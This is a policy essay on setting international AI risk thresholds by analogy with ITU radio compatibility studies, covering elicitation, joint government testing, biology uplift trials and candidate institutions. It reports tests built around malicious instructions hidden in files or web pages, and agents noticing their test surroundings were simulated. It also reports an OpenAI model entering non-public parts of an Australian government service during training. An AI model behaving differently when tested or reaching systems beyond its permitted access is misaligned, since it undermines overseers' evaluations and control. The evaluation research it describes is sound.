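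This assumes that a wider choice of models does not attract more attackers, and that attackers gain little by combining models. It also applies only to misuse. If the danger is an AI system causing harm on its own, each system is a separate source of risk, and the risks add up as interference does. States would then have to divide the tolerable risk among developers or countries, and would surely argue over whether the shares should be equal.

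### Should states start from risk or from capability?

The example starts from risk, whereas existing frameworks mostly start from capability. Schuett and colleagues asked whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, and participants on average agreed mildly (0.54). Private-sector participants averaged −0.08 and everyone else averaged 0.70. This gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because only about 25 people from the private sector answered.

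The best reason to start from risk is that a capability threshold otherwise has no stated justification. Schuett and colleagues note that it is often unclear why a given capability would pose a significant risk. A risk threshold lets readers trace the reasoning from the harm to the limit. It also lets states adjust the limit without renegotiating the whole agreement. If the number of attackers doubles, analysts can recalculate the allowed uplift while the tolerable risk stays the same. States could also compare dangers, and might discover that their rules allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from engineered pathogens, even though nobody decided that they should.

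The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Participants agreed that reliable methods are lacking (1.23), and one respondent to a public consultation run alongside the survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". In the invented example, if attacks without AI succeed 1% of the time, researchers would need about 2.5 million attempts with a model, and as many without it, to detect a rise of 0.00025 reliably. They would have to infer the uplift from easier tests, and a developer that wanted to release a model could choose the assumptions that made it look safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that capability thresholds measure risk less directly than risk thresholds do, but considers them easier to measure. An outsider can rerun a test more easily than they can check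 a guess about how many criminal groups exist.

These are serious objections to using a risk estimate as an automatic rule, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave risk out of the calculation. Survey participants had no clear view on using risk thresholds as automatic rules (mean 0.00), and they were almost as worried about the limits of capability tests (1.21) as about the limits of risk estimates. Someone who decides that a model may not "significantly help" a novice is also guessing how many dangerous novices there are and what they might do. That guess may be no better than the analysts', and because it is unstated, nobody else can examine it. Developers already make such estimates. OpenAI, for example, says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model.

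States could use both, as they do in radio, where the treaty limits the transmitter and a separate criterion specifies how much interference the receiver can tolerate. An AI treaty could set limits on test results and safeguards, while the study behind it recorded the tolerable risk and the estimates linking that risk to the limits. Inspectors would check the test results and safeguards without having to prove that a model's uplift was below 0.00025, and experts would revisit the calculation as evidence came in.

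This would work better for some dangers than for others. Analysts can at least use past cases to argue about the number of cyberattacks. They have no comparable record for a model that escapes its developer's control, so a calculation would consist almost entirely of guesses. A cautious verbal threshold is probably better there for now. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own thresholds. It says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed them, and asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe. It also acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Such differences would be a much larger problem between states.

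### Who speaks for the protected party?

Meteorologists propose the criterion that protects weather satellites, and the mobile industry has to work with it. In AI, the companies that create the risk have proposed most of the thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, that eleven other companies have followed, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The companies can also change their frameworks quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

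Incumbents in radio have a reason to ask for too much protection, whereas AI developers have a reason to offer too little. Only developers know their models well, but a protection criterion also requires knowledge of how those affected would be harmed. Hospitals know better than any developer what happens when their computers fail for a week, and national cybersecurity agencies and insurers see many such cases. Public health agencies have the equivalent knowledge of biological risks. A group of these organisations could do for AI what Working Party 7C does for weather sensors, by describing the harm to expect at each level of added risk.

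Such a group would probably ask for a limit close to zero, showing the same bias as the incumbents. It would also represent only part of the public's interest. Weather satellites gain nothing from 5G, but the people AI puts at risk also use it, and hospitals can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A very strict threshold could do them more harm than good. The experts could therefore describe the losses, but somebody with a wider mandate would have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

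Survey participants wanted many groups to have a say in that decision. They gave the highest ratings to input from academic and research institutions (1.43) and civil society (1.28), and rated AI companies (1.12) slightly above the people most affected (1.04). The general public came last (0.66), and some participants doubted that lay people know enough to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public to estimate uplift, but they could still be asked how many severe incidents a decade they would put up with.

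In a treaty negotiation, governments would speak for all these people, and many have divided interests. They are responsible for protecting the public, but they also want their companies to succeed, and their armed forces may want the capabilities a threshold would restrict. The US agencies' dispute over 24 GHz was a small example of this conflict. Countries without a frontier developer have less reason to favour a loose limit, since they face the risks without an AI industry to protect. They are also the least involved so far, and CSIS observes that voices from the Global South are conspicuously absent from the process that produced today's rules.

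## Which assumptions would AI studies have to agree on, and can tests support them?

The 5G studies that used the baseline antenna gave consistent results once their authors treated apportionment the same way. AI studies would need baseline assumptions of their own before anyone could compare their results. The invented cyberattack example needed only a few, but a real study would need at least seven:

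| Input | What states would have to fix | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The skill, money and goals of the people the limit guards against | Value judgement, informed by past cases |
| Number of attackers | How many groups would try, and how often | Forecast |
| Elicitation | How hard testers work to bring out a model's full ability | Testers can measure the effect, but the right amount depends on the attacker |
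| Tools and computing budget | The software, internet access and processing time the model gets | Same as elicitation |
| Safeguards | Which protections count, and how long attackers may try to defeat them | Measurable against known attacks, a forecast against new ones |
| Deployment | How many people can use the model, and whether they can download it | Measurable today, a forecast for later years |
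| Conversion to uplift | How much a given test score adds to an attacker's chances | Measurable in trials with people, but slowly |

Most rows involve both facts and choices. Testers can measure how much better a model performs with more computing time, but how much time to allow depends on what kind of attacker the states have in mind. A teenager with a subscription and a criminal group with a large budget would get different results from the same model.

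The choice of attacker also affects how much a given uplift matters. A novice may gain a great deal from a model and still fail, while a small gain may be enough for an experienced group to succeed. Two governments could therefore rank the same two models differently, and both be right, if one worries about lone attackers and the other about organised crime.

Studies would have to forecast the number of attackers even where good records exist, because police and insurers can count known attacks but not the people who would attack if a model made it easier. Radio engineers faced a similar problem when they had to guess how many 5G stations operators would build.

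### How far each input moves the limit

Radio engineers compare assumptions by their effect in decibels. The same method works for the cyberattack example, in which the allowed uplift was 0.00025 per attempt.

| Change to one input | Allowed uplift | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00025 | – |
| 1,000 groups instead of 100 | 0.000025 | 10 dB stricter |
| Ten attempts per group each year instead of two | 0.00005 | 7 dB stricter |
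| A quarter of the tolerable risk for hosted models instead of half | 0.000125 | 3 dB stricter |
| Safeguards that stop half of all attempts to get help | 0.0005 before safeguards | 3 dB looser |
| Safeguards that stop nine in ten | 0.0025 before safeguards | 10 dB looser |

A study that made all three stricter assumptions would produce a limit 20 dB lower, a factor of 100. The 5G studies' results spanned about 25 dB, so disagreement over three inputs could leave states almost as far apart as the radio engineers were.

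The number of groups is probably the most troublesome input, because it is easy to get wrong by a factor of ten and no test of the model can reveal the error. The share for hosted models matters less and is easier to handle, since states can settle it by bargaining.

The safeguards rows assume that a blocked attacker gives up, so they can overstate the protection. Suppose safeguards stop nine requests in ten, a 10 dB reduction, but an attacker can ask ten times. If each request has an independent chance of getting through, 65% of attackers will get help at least once, and the reduction shrinks to about 2 dB. A study would therefore have to specify the number of retries as well as the share of requests that safeguards block.

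### The same model with different settings

Elicitation can change a model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goal a model has to work out by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

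The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. With the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's earlier reasoning from step to step and condenses long conversations, which engineers call compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the September version of the model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

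| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, but the same pattern on a hacking test would be serious. The invented example set the capability threshold at a score of 42.5%. With the standard set-up, this model would score below the threshold at medium effort and above it at high effort. With the adapted set-up, it would score far above the threshold at either effort level.

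The computing budget also needs a careful definition. With the standard set-up, the medium-effort run cost about $48,000 and the maximum-effort run about $26,000, because a model that reasoned more needed fewer moves to finish a game. A protocol that capped reasoning effort to save money could therefore have lowered the score and raised the cost.

OpenAI had found the memory effect in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company retained the model's reasoning and enabled compaction. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

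People disagree about which score counts. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. That objection is reasonable when comparing different companies' models on equal terms. In a study of risk, the higher score is the relevant one, as long as attackers can use the same settings. OpenAI describes them as settings in its programming interface, so an attacker with access to it would not need special skill to use them.

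OpenAI also had a reason to investigate, because it wanted a better score. On a test of dangerous ability, a low score can let a developer release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards, so the developer has much less reason to check for wrong settings. States could therefore leave elicitation to a model's developer only if they checked its work.

For models that anyone can download, testers would also have to consider what outsiders might add later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning systems are open source and run offline. The competition's games and rules may differ from those of the company tests, so this result does not show that the team beat Astra's standard score. But it does suggest that a developer's tests before release may understate what a downloadable model can eventually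 do.

### Occasional success and reliable success

Studies would also need a shared definition of success for tasks that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so one laboratory could correctly report 20% and another 89% for the same model and task.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested the opposite end of this range. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Across all 18 models, the share of questions a model got right at least once was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the share it got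 right consistently.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the difference between the two measures matters for any threshold.

The right measure depends on the step of the attack. An attacker can search for a flaw in a copy of some software as often as they like, so one success in ten is enough. Breaking into a hospital's live network takes more reliability, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A long attack without human help also needs reliability at every step. If a model completes each of 20 steps 95% of the time, it completes all 20 only 36% of the time. Safeguards need reliability most of all, since attackers will look for the cases where they fail.

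### What governments found when they tested together

Government institutes have already tried to run AI tests on a common basis. Their group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In a later exercise, the third and largest, the institutes tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise* and say the aim was to learn about methods rather than rank models.

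Singapore led one half of the exercise, in which institutes tested for fraud and leaks of private data. They gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. To pass, a model had to refuse the malicious requests, ignore the hidden instructions and complete the innocent tasks without causing harm. The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

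The institutes then compared human graders with two other models that graded the same transcripts. One model disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way from chance alone. The choice of grader could change a score by more than that.

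Some of the disagreements came from clear errors, such as when both grading models treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Other disagreements came from unclear rules. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, while some of the grading models passed it because it had not finished.

The human graders also disagreed about what counts as harm. They were unsure whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) attributes such inconsistencies to differing opinions on a task and its context. A better grading guide can get graders to apply the same rule, but someone still has to decide what that rule should be.

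The results in Farsi show another way to misread a score. When an innocent user's task could lead to a leak of private data, the smaller model scored better in Farsi than in English, which looked like stronger protection. The Canadian team that checked the transcripts concluded that the models were worse at using tools in Farsi, so they often started harmful tasks but failed to finish them. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A study would therefore have to measure separately whether a model attempts harmful tasks and whether it can complete them, or it could rate a model as safe when the model is only less capable.

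In the other half of the exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models on hacking puzzles. They agreed on a default set-up of ten attempts per task, two software tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). They then changed one setting at a time, much as radio engineers do in a sensitivity analysis.

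The choice of test mattered more than any setting. Seah and colleagues call the two models E and F:

| Average success rate | Intercode (79 tasks) | Cybench (40 harder tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 67.5% | 10.5% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 8.2% |

Both models would reach a 42.5% threshold on Intercode, but neither would on Cybench. States would therefore have to agree on the exact tasks before they could sensibly debate what the score should be.

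Most of the settings made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and both models had nearly stopped improving before one million tokens. When testers removed a tool, the models usually found a way around the problem. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by 39% but had no clear effect on Model F. (The closing summary of the exercise mistakenly swaps the two models.)

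This seems to conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where changing two settings tripled a score. The likely explanation is that extra resources help only models that can use them. Model E often reached its token limit because it kept repeating plans that had already failed, so more tokens let it repeat them more. Results from two fairly weak models therefore don't show that elicitation hardly matters. Seah and colleagues similarly warn that a low limit could understate the ability of more capable models.

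The tests themselves also had faults. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one task the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the faults don't explain every failure, but they probably made both models look weaker than they were. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and a few agents in the exercise remarked that their surroundings were simulated.

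### From test scores to attackers

Even a perfect test score would not show how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers can measure this more directly by giving some people a model, giving others only the internet, and comparing how well they perform. Two such biology trials from 2026 had very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people who could use leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without models (6.6%).

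So few people finished that this comparison shows very little. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. People with models got further through the procedures on 21 of 22 steps, which makes some benefit more likely than none.

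*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 57 novices at computers, giving them difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.2 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

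These results are compatible, because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing the work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how to hold and move things. But a government wanting a loose limit would cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, and one wanting a strict limit would cite the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The two estimates differ by a factor of three, or about 5 dB. With a shared baseline, both governments would at least have to say which parts of an attack happen on a screen and which need practical skill.

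The uncertainty within each trial matters just as much. If attacks succeed 1% of the time without AI, the limit of 0.00025 in the invented example permits a relative increase of only 2.5%. The interval in the laboratory trial runs from a 26% decrease to a 162% increase. A trial of that size can suggest that a model does not triple people's chances of success, but it could not confirm that a model met the limit.

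Larger trials would help only to a limited extent. Researchers would need more than 600 participants, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. If states want thresholds that trials can support, they will have to set them in coarse steps, such as a doubling or a tenfold increase, and accept that smaller effects will go undetected.

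They would also have to decide how to read an uncertain result. A cautious government would judge a model by the top of the interval, 2.6, and a more permissive government by the middle, 1.4. Ericsson's and Nokia's 5G results varied for the same reason. More data would narrow the interval, but choosing between its middle and its top would still be a value judgement.

Trials on cyberattacks should be easier to run than trials on biology. Attackers do most of their work on computers, so a test can closely resemble the real task, and participants don't need a laboratory or eight weeks of practice. Defenders would be the hardest part to imitate, because they notice intrusions, repair flaws and may be using the same models as the attackers.

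### What a common protocol would settle

A protocol could settle most disputes about settings, because testers can run a model under each setting and compare the results. States would do better to agree on rules than on fixed values. A limit of 2.5 million tokens will look small in a few years, but a rule to raise the limit until scores stop rising would still work. Seah and colleagues similarly recommend a quick trial of settings for each model, a token limit beyond the point of diminishing returns, and a check that every task is solvable.

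Governments have made some progress on this. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that members of the international network reached a "preliminary consensus" on automated testing in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI (2026) has since announced a best-practice document from the network. Such practices are probably a good place to begin, because members can agree on them without agreeing on how dangerous any model is.

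Grading disputes would be harder to settle for some dangers than for others. In the hacking puzzles, a model succeeds when it finds a hidden piece of text, so graders have little to argue about. Countries differ on what counts as private, so they could disagree about whether an agent has leaked private data. Easier grading would be another reason for states to set their first threshold for cyberattacks.

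A protocol could reduce disagreement about uplift, but not for long. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by September OpenAI had released Astra. Without a new trial, analysts would have to guess how much more the newer model helps a novice. The protocol could specify how long a trial remains valid and how to adjust its result for a stronger model, but states could dispute the adjustment because it would be an estimate.

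A protocol would mostly reveal disagreement about the number of attackers and the future spread of models. Two governments could use the same test, settings and uplift estimate and still arrive at very different limits because they expect different numbers of attackers. Their intelligence agencies may have the best evidence but be the least willing to share it. If the study reported a limit for each estimate of attacker numbers, negotiators could choose one in between, or start with the stricter limit and relax it if attacks stayed rare. Starting with the looser limit and tightening it later, as states chose to do for 5G near 24 GHz, would be riskier for models that people can download, because a developer cannot recall the copies if the looser limit turns out to be wrong.

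## Who could commission and carry out the studies?

At the ITU, a conference of states asks for the studies, a preparatory meeting assigns them to a working party, and the next conference uses the results. An AI compatibility study would need someone to commission it, people able to run the tests, and a negotiation that would use the results. No single organisation provides all three for AI.

The main candidates differ in whether they have a mandate from states, in their technical skill, and in whether they can get access to models, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards. It also matters whether both the United States and China take part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about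 15%. A threshold that either country ignored would therefore miss much of what it was meant to limit.

| Candidate | Mandate from states | Technical skill | Access to models | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | To assess evidence and discuss it | Experts who review research | None of their own | Both, but the US keeps its distance |
| Network of AI safety institutes | To improve testing methods | Strongest | Through some members' agreements with companies | US only |
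| OECD | To advise its members | Policy analysis and definitions | What companies choose to report | US only |
| ITU | A treaty for radio, but only standards work for AI | Strong in radio, limited in AI risk | None | Both |
| US–China dialogue | From the two presidents | Whatever their agencies supply | Potentially the best | Both, and nobody else |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies that formally resemble the ITU's study groups and conference: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which has 40 members from all five UN regions. In July 2026 they presented its first report in Geneva to the Global Dialogue, the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states.

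The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The panel could keep to this and still work on thresholds. The 5G task group recommended no limit either, but it reported which limit would follow from each set of assumptions.

A lack of data is a bigger obstacle. The panel reviews other people's research and does not test models itself. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists objections to such scientific panels. One is that companies restrict access to the data researchers need, whereas climate scientists have plenty. Another is that states could politicise the work. A third is that the UN's climate panel built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, which AI lacks. The third objection is weaker for a study of one danger, such as cyberattacks, than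 for a panel that must cover all of AI.

The panel's yearly schedule is also slow for this purpose. Its report estimates that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, which would mean a three- to eightfold increase between annual reports. The panel could usefully review a study's methods, but its figures on what models can do would be out of date before states had finished discussing them.

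The Global Dialogue would be the obvious audience for such a study, but it is a forum for discussion and does not negotiate treaties. Its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term. The Dialogue's members may also have other priorities. In the consultations before the Geneva session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

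The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. This kept the country involved, but it was a much smaller step than asking the UN to help set a limit on American companies.

### The institutes, the OECD and the ITU

The network of AI safety institutes is the best candidate to carry out the tests. Its members have already run joint tests and learned how much graders, tools and faulty tasks can affect a score. However, China was not among the network's ten founding members in 2024.

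Some of the institutes can also test models before release. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are with CAISI, not the network. When the institutes jointly tested hacking ability, they used openly available models, which they could test without any company's permission.

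CAISI's access is less secure than it looks from the list of companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's tests at all. If the security agencies get the best access, they will probably share less with foreign partners than a standards agency would.

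The OECD has done more than most organisations to clarify what a threshold is. It helped convene the workshop on risk thresholds and run the expert survey, and a study could adopt its taxonomy of AI incidents. It also runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, through which developers describe how they manage risk. Governments updated this framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it. Developers' descriptions are no substitute for tests, and China is not an OECD member.

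The ITU counts both powers as members, lets companies take part, and has run technical studies for decades. But its mandate to prepare treaty limits covers radio, and its radio engineers have no special knowledge of cyberattacks or pathogens. Its work on AI takes place elsewhere in the organisation, including in a standards-sector study group that works on benchmarks. The ITU also held a workshop on AI testing at a summit in Geneva in July, where a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models.

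The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. States could copy the ITU's procedures to study AI risk, but they would have to expand the ITU's role considerably before it could run such a study itself.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

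American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on AI in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Talks became likely again two years later, when Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors (Brookings, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

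The United States and China agreed on more at the Washington summit in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement used "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed on its term.

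The American accounts have gone further than the Chinese ones since then:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Next exchange by November 2026 | Next exchange in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Not in the public summary |
| Military use | Bessent reports agreement on human involvement | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

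Bessent's most important remark for an AI compatibility study was about testing. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was an expectation rather than an agreement, and exchanging practices is much less than adopting a common protocol. It is still the closest the two governments have publicly come to discussing the inputs a study would need.

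Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public positions on AI regulation remained far apart, with Trump warning that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The hour-long meeting left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

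The next day Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, so the scope is unclear. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, whatever a model can do, so the two governments could agree on it without testing any models.

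The incident channel needs a threshold so that each government knows which events to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements had not given a threshold, said who would staff the channel, or explained what should happen after an alert. Neither government seems to have published a threshold by early December. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet.

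The United States and China would need at least two thresholds for reporting AI incidents, one for an immediate call and one for a slower technical report. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) proposes that developers report incidents such as stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control within about 72 hours, close to the period in New York's law. That may be fast enough for a regulator, but an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

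An alert threshold would be much easier for states to agree on first than a limit on models, because a government that crosses it has to send a message rather than hold back a product. Officials would also have to define "serious incident" together, which they would need to do before any later study of how much harm to tolerate.

The dialogue is a weaker candidate for the testing itself. Neither government is likely to give the other its best closed models. American officials can already download many Chinese models, although Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese companies are becoming less open under commercial pressure. Chinese officials have no comparable way to examine a closed American model. Each country could still test its own models under a shared protocol and exchange the results. They could check each other's methods first by testing a downloadable model that both already have.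 Because the model would be the same, any difference in scores would come from their methods.

Some Chinese experts favour steps on this scale. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology, and joint or parallel exercises. EconoTimes reports a similar view from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He said cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder progress.

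### Companies as witnesses

Both companies and states submit studies to the ITU. This worked reasonably well in the 5G case, where the equipment makers' results overlapped with those of the satellite agencies when all of them used the same assumptions.

AI studies would depend on companies even more. A regulator can buy a base station and measure it, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. Developers also hold most of the test results, and they have records of how people try to misuse their products. A study that excluded company evidence to avoid bias would rely on older models and weaker data, and could badly underestimate the danger.

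Some incidents also happen where no outsider would see them. OpenAI has reported that, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Evidence of such incidents is valuable for estimating risk, but outsiders depend on the company to find them and report them fully.

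Developers have a clear conflict of interest because they gain from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. In radio, the satellite agencies had their own engineers and an equally strong interest in finding errors in the mobile industry's studies. AI developers have no comparable opponent. A developer may gladly expose a rival's poor test, but all developers share an interest in a loose limit.

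Independent testers are the obvious remedy. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed beyond the government institutes. They also complained that outsiders can see little of how laboratories manage risk beyond what the companies publish. Some suggested separating information for the public from information for evaluators only. A study could publish its methods and final scores but give full transcripts, including those that would help an attacker, only to the testers.

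Letting someone other than the developer choose the tests would also help. A company could run the agreed tasks on its own computers, where the model is secure, while an institute watched and added some tasks the company had not seen. A second institute could then repeat a sample of the tasks. This would reveal badly configured tests as well as dishonest ones, and bad configuration is probably the more common problem.

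Companies might still refuse to cooperate, particularly while access is voluntary. In the 5G studies, the mobile industry supplied no measurements of how real antennas leak power, so the task group kept the more cautious antenna pattern as its baseline. An AI study could likewise give no credit for safeguards that testers had no chance to attack. In the invented cyberattack example, a developer that refused access would lose the tenfold increase in allowed uplift available for strong safeguards, which would give it a good reason to cooperate.

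Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because few experts on frontier models have no ties to the industry. The Brookings Institution, which published the account by Tanner and colleagues, lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors, though it says donations do not influence its findings. States could reduce the problem by charging developers a fee and letting a public body choose and pay the testers.

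Government testers are not neutral either. The administration that oversees CAISI wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and Bessent has called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. So a second opinion from another country's institute would be useful even if companies played no part.

### A few powers or every state?

Small groups such as the OECD and the G7 can often set policy quickly because their members already agree on a lot, as *International AI Institutions* explains. The United States and China agree on little, but they could still move faster than 193 states because only two governments would have to accept each assumption. They could also share sensitive evidence that they would never put before the whole UN.

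GCSP's article argues that the major powers already agree on the dangers that matter most: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It adds that South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all use a reference point near 10^26 training operations. This common ground is encouraging, but neither the list nor the reference point sets a tolerable level for any of these dangers.

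One argument for a universal body is that countries without frontier developers also have to live with whatever risk the United States and China decide to accept. Australians had no say in how OpenAI tested the model that entered their government's system, and a US-China channel would not by itself have alerted them. Many countries without frontier developers will use the models, and some will host data centres where a developer could train the next one. These countries are more likely to enforce a limit if they helped set it.

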